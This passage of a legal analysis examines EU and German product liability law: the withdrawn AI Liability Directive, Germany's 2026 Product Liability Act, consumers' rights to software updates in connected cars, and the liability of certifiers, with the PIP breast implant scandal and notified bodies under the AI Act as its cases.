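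Under Article 4, the court would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output or failure to produce one. The claimant would have had to prove a breach of a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the output or failure led to the damage. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Defendants could have rebutted the presumption in every case.

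This would have eased only part of the strict proof of causation that claims under section 823(1) require. If a bank carelessly used a faulty credit-scoring system, a rejected applicant would have had help linking that carelessness to the score but would still have had to prove that the score caused a financial loss.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw no foreseeable agreement on the proposal. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. The withdrawn proposal was meant to complement the Revised Directive, which does not by itself provide compensation for purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. The Revised Directive also gives companies no claims of their own and does not make a firm liable merely because it uses someone else's AI system. Victims in these cases must rely on national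 tort and contract law and, where they apply, data protection and anti-discrimination law.

### The German Act and its critics

The German government's bill replaces the Product Liability Act of 1989. The Bundestag scheduled its final vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the Act that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules take effect on 9 December. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects courts will have to work out when a software error entitles someone to compensation.

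The government's bill contains neither the 500-euro deduction nor the German cap, and it has no section on compulsory insurance. It extends the existing rule for damaged property to data, so the owner can demand the money needed to restore the files instead of waiting for the manufacturer to do it. It also requires judgments to be published, which could help later claimants find out about similar defects.

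In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) criticised the wider scope of product liability, including its extension to software, but welcomed the government's decision not to add stricter national rules. The objection to software had little practical use by then, because Germany had to implement the Revised Directive.

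The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2026) records the public hearing that its legal affairs committee held on 13 April 2026. Julian Kulaga represented the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) and submitted its position as *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026). Two legal scholars also submitted written opinions. Gerhard Wagner of Humboldt University, who had already analysed the European reform in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0* (2025), submitted *Gutachtliche Stellungnahme* (2026). Christiane Wendehorst, whose idea of direct claims against manufacturers Rott had discussed in 2018, submitted *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026).

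DIHK accepted that liability law needed modernising, but its statement in the collection published by the Bundestag warned that companies could lose trade secrets through disclosure. This is a serious concern for a company whose main asset is its code. DIHK wanted an in-camera procedure, in which a court examines confidential material without showing it to the other side. But a judge alone is unlikely to find a defect in the code, and the consumer's expert may need to examine it too. Article 9 requires courts to consider trade secrets and lets them protect confidentiality, which is a reasonable compromise if the expert still gets access.

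The government expected disclosure to cost companies about 26,000 euros a year in total, and the courts of the German states about 35,000 euros. These low figures suggest that the government expected few disclosure orders, although the estimates can include little for the loss of a valuable secret. They also suggest that disclosure may not help consumers much in practice.

DIHK also accused the government of going further than the Revised Directive in its treatment of digital design files, such as those that control a 3D printer. Parliament and Council wanted liability for these files only if someone develops or supplies them in the course of business. The bill expressly exempts non-commercial open-source software but not non-commercial design files. Courts may still reach the same result, because the bill's definition of placing a product on the market requires commercial activity, but an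 express exemption would have been clearer.

DIHK opposed collective actions over defective products, especially those funded by third parties, and called them a disadvantage for Germany as a business location. But consumers like the family with the heating controller may need them. An expert's examination of the software could easily cost more than the 1,200 euros at stake, so few families would sue alone, even with the new presumptions. If the same fault has damaged thousands of homes, a collective action can spread the cost of one examination over all of them.

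## Safety updates and the liability of product certifiers

Rott has also written about who must prevent harm before anyone has a claim. He asks what manufacturers and sellers owe when a product's software becomes unsafe with age, and what a private certifier owes to users of a dangerous product it approved.

### The 2018 demand for updates

Software that was secure on the day of sale can become insecure as attackers find new methods. In 2018 German law gave the owner no clear right to have it repaired. Rott conceded that nobody could strictly demand an update on the basis of the manufacturer's duty to monitor its products under section 823(1). A warning was enough, because an owner who stops using the product is out of danger. Under product safety law, a manufacturer generally had to recall a product only if an authority ordered it to. A buyer could try to derive a right to updates from the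 purpose of the contract or the principle of good faith, but the outcome was uncertain.

Rott wanted express duties in both product safety law and contract law. Under product safety law, a manufacturer that learned of a security flaw would have to act without waiting for an order, normally by supplying an update, with a recall only as a last resort. Breach of this duty could also have supported a compensation claim under section 823(2). Under contract law, the buyer's contractual partner would have to keep the product safe and working for its whole usual lifetime, even if this meant keeping an online service running.

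### What a car buyer can demand

The EU adopted two directives on consumer contracts in 2019. Directive (EU) 2019/771 covers the sale of goods, including goods with digital elements, and Directive (EU) 2019/770 covers digital content and services that consumers acquire separately. The German rules took effect on 1 January 2022 (Kahl and Lie 2022, *Impact of the new digital purchase law on connected vehicle services*). *The Digitalisation of Cars and the New Digital Consumer Contract Law* (Rott 2021) examines both directives using the car as an example. The United Nations estimates that a car contains up to 150 electronic control units and about 100 million lines of code.

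The seller of a car is responsible for the digital elements the car needs to perform its functions, even if another company supplies them. Rott argues that these "functions" include everything the parties agreed on and everything a buyer can normally expect. If the seller advertised the car with navigation, the maps and the incoming traffic data must work too, even though the car can drive without them. The seller cannot avoid this responsibility by telling the buyer to download the software from the manufacturer's website.

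A contract can leave a digital service to an outside provider, just as a shop can sell a phone without an operating system. Rott accepts this only if the separation is genuine. He considers it artificial if the contract specifies the provider, or if the buyer only has to register with the manufacturer to get the service for free. If a car buyer later adds a newly developed parking app, the car's seller is not responsible for it. The buyer must then turn to the app's supplier, which may be based outside the EU.

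Under Directive 2019/771, the seller must ensure that the buyer is told about and receives the updates needed to keep the car in line with the contract, including security updates. If the contract provides for a continuous digital service, this duty lasts at least two years from delivery, and longer if the service runs longer. Otherwise, it lasts as long as the buyer can reasonably expect. According to the recitals, this period may exceed the seller's normal liability period, especially for security updates. It could come close to the "whole usual lifetime" that Rott demanded in 2018, but only if courts interpret the rule generously. Rott found much of the detail unclear. In his view, buyers can expect reasonable but not absolute security. He suggests the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 as a minimum for cars sold after its adoption.

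The main weakness is that the duty falls on a dealer who can't write the update. Rott argues that the dealer can't simply plead impossibility, since the dealer has to get the update from the manufacturer or another supplier. If they refuse, developing one will usually be disproportionate for the dealer, who may then decline to repair the car. Replacing it with another car of the same model is pointless if both run the same software.

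The buyer can only reduce the price or, unless the defect is minor, end the contract. A defect in brake software is never minor. The higher regional court in Cologne also found that a defect in a navigation system was not minor, because the system's price of 2,390 euros plus the repair costs exceeded five per cent of the car's price. A Düsseldorf court treated a broken infotainment control on the steering wheel as minor because the driver could use another button. A price reduction compensates the buyer but leaves the car insecure.

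Defects are also difficult to prove. Suppose the brakes fail eighteen months after delivery and the car burns out. The seller's general burden of proof ends after one year, but it continues for digital elements that the contract requires the seller to supply continuously. The buyer may therefore have to show whether the brakes or their software failed. In *Faber*, the buyer of a burned-out car did not have to explain the cause. Rott would extend that judgment and require the seller to prove that the software was in order. He thinks sellers can do this because software does not wear out. But an independent dealer knows no more about the code than the buyer does, so the proposal works only if the manufacturer cooperates.

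Neither directive covers compensation for an accident. Since German dealers are seldom at fault for hidden software errors, an injured driver still has to claim from the manufacturer or another supplier.

### The manufacturer's duties

In June 2021 the European Commission proposed a General Product Safety Regulation to replace Directive 2001/95/EC. Rott discussed the proposal in *The Digitalisation of EU Product Safety Law*, a blog article published that September. The EU adopted the final version as Regulation (EU) 2023/988, which has applied since 13 December 2024.

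Only a few member states had applied product safety law to standalone software. The Commission said its proposal would settle the question, but Rott observed that it did so in a rather hidden way, by defining a product as an "item". The adopted Regulation keeps that word and does not name software in the definition. It is clearer about connected products: where the nature of the product requires it, a safety assessment must consider cybersecurity and any ability to learn or evolve. Rott had welcomed both points, since a hacker could steer a smart car into a tree and the old law focused mainly on safety at the time of first sale.

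Rott was more worried about online trade. Authorities cannot inspect producers outside the EU, and dangerous goods now arrive in small parcels instead of containers. Online marketplaces had no duty to monitor the safety of what others sold through them. The Regulation still imposes no general duty to monitor, but marketplaces must act on an authority's order within two working days and process other safety notices within three. A business in the EU must also be responsible for each product, and authorities can buy samples under a cover identity.

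Test purchases and cybersecurity checks cost money, and Rott noted that a lack of staff and funds had weakened enforcement even in Germany. The Regulation requires states to give their authorities the necessary resources, without naming an amount. Consumer organisations can partly make up for weak public enforcement by bringing representative actions. Rott described this as a possible partial privatisation of enforcement, which would require financial support for the organisations. A business that recalls a product must normally offer consumers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

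The Regulation also partly meets Rott's 2018 demand for an automatic duty to react. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must correct the problem and inform consumers immediately, without waiting for an order. But the manufacturer may recall the product instead of updating it, and the duty concerns health and safety, so a flaw that only exposes private data does not trigger it.

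The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is a separate law that comes closer to what Rott asked for. It requires manufacturers of most connected products to deal with security flaws for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and normally for at least five years. They must generally provide security updates for free. The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. It does not cover cars that fall under the EU's type-approval rules, which have their own cybersecurity requirements.

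Article 11(2) of the Revised Directive limits the manufacturer's usual defence that a defect arose only after the product came onto the market. The defence is unavailable if the product is unsafe because it lacks a necessary software update that the manufacturer was able to supply. Suppose a car comes onto the market in 2027, experts discover a flaw in its braking software in 2032, and the manufacturer does nothing. If a hacker then uses the flaw to disable the brakes, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by proving that the software met every security standard in 2027. If the manufacturer offered an update and the owner did not install it, the defence remains available because the missing update is outside the manufacturer's control.

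According to its recitals, the Revised Directive does not itself oblige anyone to supply updates. A manufacturer could therefore stop supporting an old model and accept the risk of claims, unless another law forbids it. The ten-year limit on most claims also weakens the incentive to keep updating a product as it ages.

### The breast implant scandal

Updates can protect people only if someone notices that a product has become unsafe. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the bankrupt French firm that Rott cited in his case for compulsory insurance, concealed that from 2001 many of its breast implants contained industrial silicone instead of the medical grade it had declared. The implants often tore and leaked, causing inflammation. By 2007 or 2008 the French health authority had indications that they ruptured about twice as often as competing products, but it recommended removing them only about three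 years later.

PIP's insolvency left the women looking for someone else to pay. *Ramsch-Implantate* ("Junk implants"), a 2014 essay by Rott and the legal scholar Carola Glinski, describes how the other routes to compensation failed. Surgeons could not have recognised the wrong silicone. Several subsidiaries of one chemical group had supplied it, so a patient could not prove which had made the material in her implant. A French fund for crime victims paid at most 3,000 euros each. In one German case, the health insurer had to pay for the removal, less a patient contribution of 280 euros, but not the 4,100 euros for a replacement.

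TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP, acted as a notified body, a private organisation that a state designates to check products against European safety rules before sale. Under European law, the manufacturer of breast implants declared that they met the rules and attached the CE mark, without needing approval from a public authority. For high-risk devices, however, a notified body first had to examine the design and the quality assurance system. It then had to carry out regular inspections to check that the manufacturer was applying that system, and it was allowed to make unannounced visits.

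TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP could prepare its factory. The design file described medical silicone, and TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or check the business records. An unannounced visit by the French authority exposed the fraud in 2010.

### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed in 2012 and claimed 40,000 euros from TÜV Rheinland. The regional court in Frankenthal dismissed the claim in 2013, reasoning that a notified body accompanies the manufacturer through the approval procedure and does not have to uncover deliberate fraud. The appeal court in Zweibrücken agreed, and the Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, as CMS's *PIP-case* (2017) recounts.

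In its judgment of 16 February 2017 in case C-219/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the notified body's duties also serve to protect patients, which the Zweibrücken court had denied. But the Court of Justice found no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. A notified body must take all necessary steps only once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. Mezher (2017) points out in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the judgment clarified the certifier's role more than it decided whether TÜV Rheinland was liable, a question the court left to national law.

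The Federal Court of Justice accepted in June 2017 that a notified body can be liable under section 823(2), but found no breach in Schmitt's case. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), more than 240 German decisions went in the company's favour, and the last pending claim failed for good in autumn 2023. The company also says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain rejected claims.

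French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held the company liable to six distributors and more than 1,600 women. It criticised the announced visits and said inspectors should have noticed how little medical silicone PIP was buying. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this judgment in July 2015, and hundreds of women had to return money they had received (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). In January 2017 the Toulon court again ruled against the company, in a case brought by about 20,000 women, and ordered it to make a provisional payment of 3,000 euros to each of them (Medical Xpress, 2017).

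France's Court of Cassation then overturned the 2015 acquittal and ordered a new hearing (Hielard and Taix, 2018). In January 2021 the Versailles appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in a parallel case, but four months later the Paris appeal court found it negligent. TÜV Rheinland rejected that finding in *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, arguing that detecting fraud was not its role and that it had never been aware of signs that the implants broke the rules.

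### Should the certifier pay?

Rott and Glinski argued for liability before the Luxembourg judgment. Under the free movement of goods, a member state must admit a product with a CE mark without checking it again, which they considered acceptable only if somebody reliable had already checked it. They objected that, if the Frankenthal court were right, a certificate would show only that a manufacturer knows how to make a safe product, not that it makes one. They did not consider unannounced visits the only possible method, but thought TÜV Rheinland should at least have looked at the delivery notes.

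The Court of Justice rejected this as a general reading of the directive. Their other argument, which does not depend on that reading, is that tort law can compensate people who suffer when public safety rules prove too weak. A certifier can therefore owe users more care under section 823(1) than the directive requires, because the purpose of a certificate is to make other people trust the product. They add that years of announced visits can even encourage fraud. Notified bodies also compete for manufacturers' business across the EU, and without the threat of liability they might compete by checking less.

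Rott edited the volume *Certification – Trust, Accountability, Liability* (2019) and wrote its chapter on the lessons of the PIP scandal, according to the University of Oldenburg's list of his writings. In *Regulating certification bodies in the field of medical devices* (2019), Glinski and Rott examined how tort law can complement public regulation. They noted that national courts may reach different results because the EU has not harmonised tort law. In *The Role and Liability of Certification Organisations in Transnational Value Chains*, they discuss similar failures outside medicine. The Ali Enterprises factory in Pakistan burned down and the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed after certifiers had approved businesses operating in them.

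One argument against liability is its cost. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns that notified bodies would need more insurance and would pass the expense on to manufacturers and then to consumers, and that certification would take longer. Delay can also harm patients if it keeps a useful device off the market. Liability could also be unfair, because a certifier that earns a modest fee could have to pay for all the damage caused by a manufacturer that deceived it. Rott and Glinski answer that the manufacturer's own liability is not enough when the manufacturer harms thousands of people and goes bankrupt. That explains why victims need another defendant, but not why it should be the certifier instead of a compulsory insurance fund. Their argument about incentives is stronger, because the certifier inspects the factory and an insurer or fund does not.

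Under the standard set in Luxembourg, a certifier must investigate if it has evidence of a problem, so it can reduce its duties by looking less. In 2015 the Federal Court of Justice did not consider TÜV Rheinland, the market leader, negligent for being unaware until 2008 of a warning about PIP that the American Food and Drug Administration had issued in 2001. Rott cited this as an example of a court demanding too little. A duty to follow published warnings and compare a manufacturer's purchases with its output would cost far less than testing every batch.

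Causation was another obstacle. The Frankenthal court wanted the patient to show that an inspection at a particular time would have uncovered the fraud. Rott and Glinski would have eased this burden, since PIP apparently used industrial silicone almost all the time except when it expected inspectors. But the Toulon court had also accused TÜV Rheinland of sending inspectors who were not qualified to examine medical materials. If so, they might have missed the fraud even on a surprise visit.

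The EU has since adopted Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which requires notified bodies to make unannounced inspections of manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years and to test samples. This supports Rott and Glinski's view of what adequate supervision requires. It also helps TÜV Rheinland's legal defence, since the legislature would hardly have needed to add the duty if the old directive had already contained it.

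### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act relies less on outside certifiers than the rules on implants did. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, may do so only if they have fully applied recognised technical standards. Otherwise, they need an outside certifier, known as a notified body. AI in a product that already requires an outside check, as many medical devices do, goes through that product's procedure.

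Rott's publication lists include no work on notified bodies under the AI Act, so applying his argument to them is an inference. The closest parallel is with biometric systems, where the notified body examines the provider's technical documentation and quality management system, then audits the provider periodically to make sure it maintains and applies that system. This resembles the duty that the courts disputed in the PIP case. The AI Act does not expressly require unannounced audits, and a dishonest provider could show the auditors one version of its software and sell another. Comparing the approved version with the one customers use would be equivalent to checking PIP's delivery notes.

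The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance, unless the state bears the liability, but does not specify when they must compensate an injured person. The Revised Directive does not list them among the businesses liable for defective products either. If courts follow the reasoning in C-219/15, national tort law will determine whether notified bodies are liable, and claimants may again succeed in France but fail in Germany. When a provider assesses its own system, there is no certifier to sue. Rott and Glinski base their case for outside checks on the free movement of goods. That case would be stronger for self-assessed systems, because they can be sold across the EU with a CE mark although only the provider has examined them.
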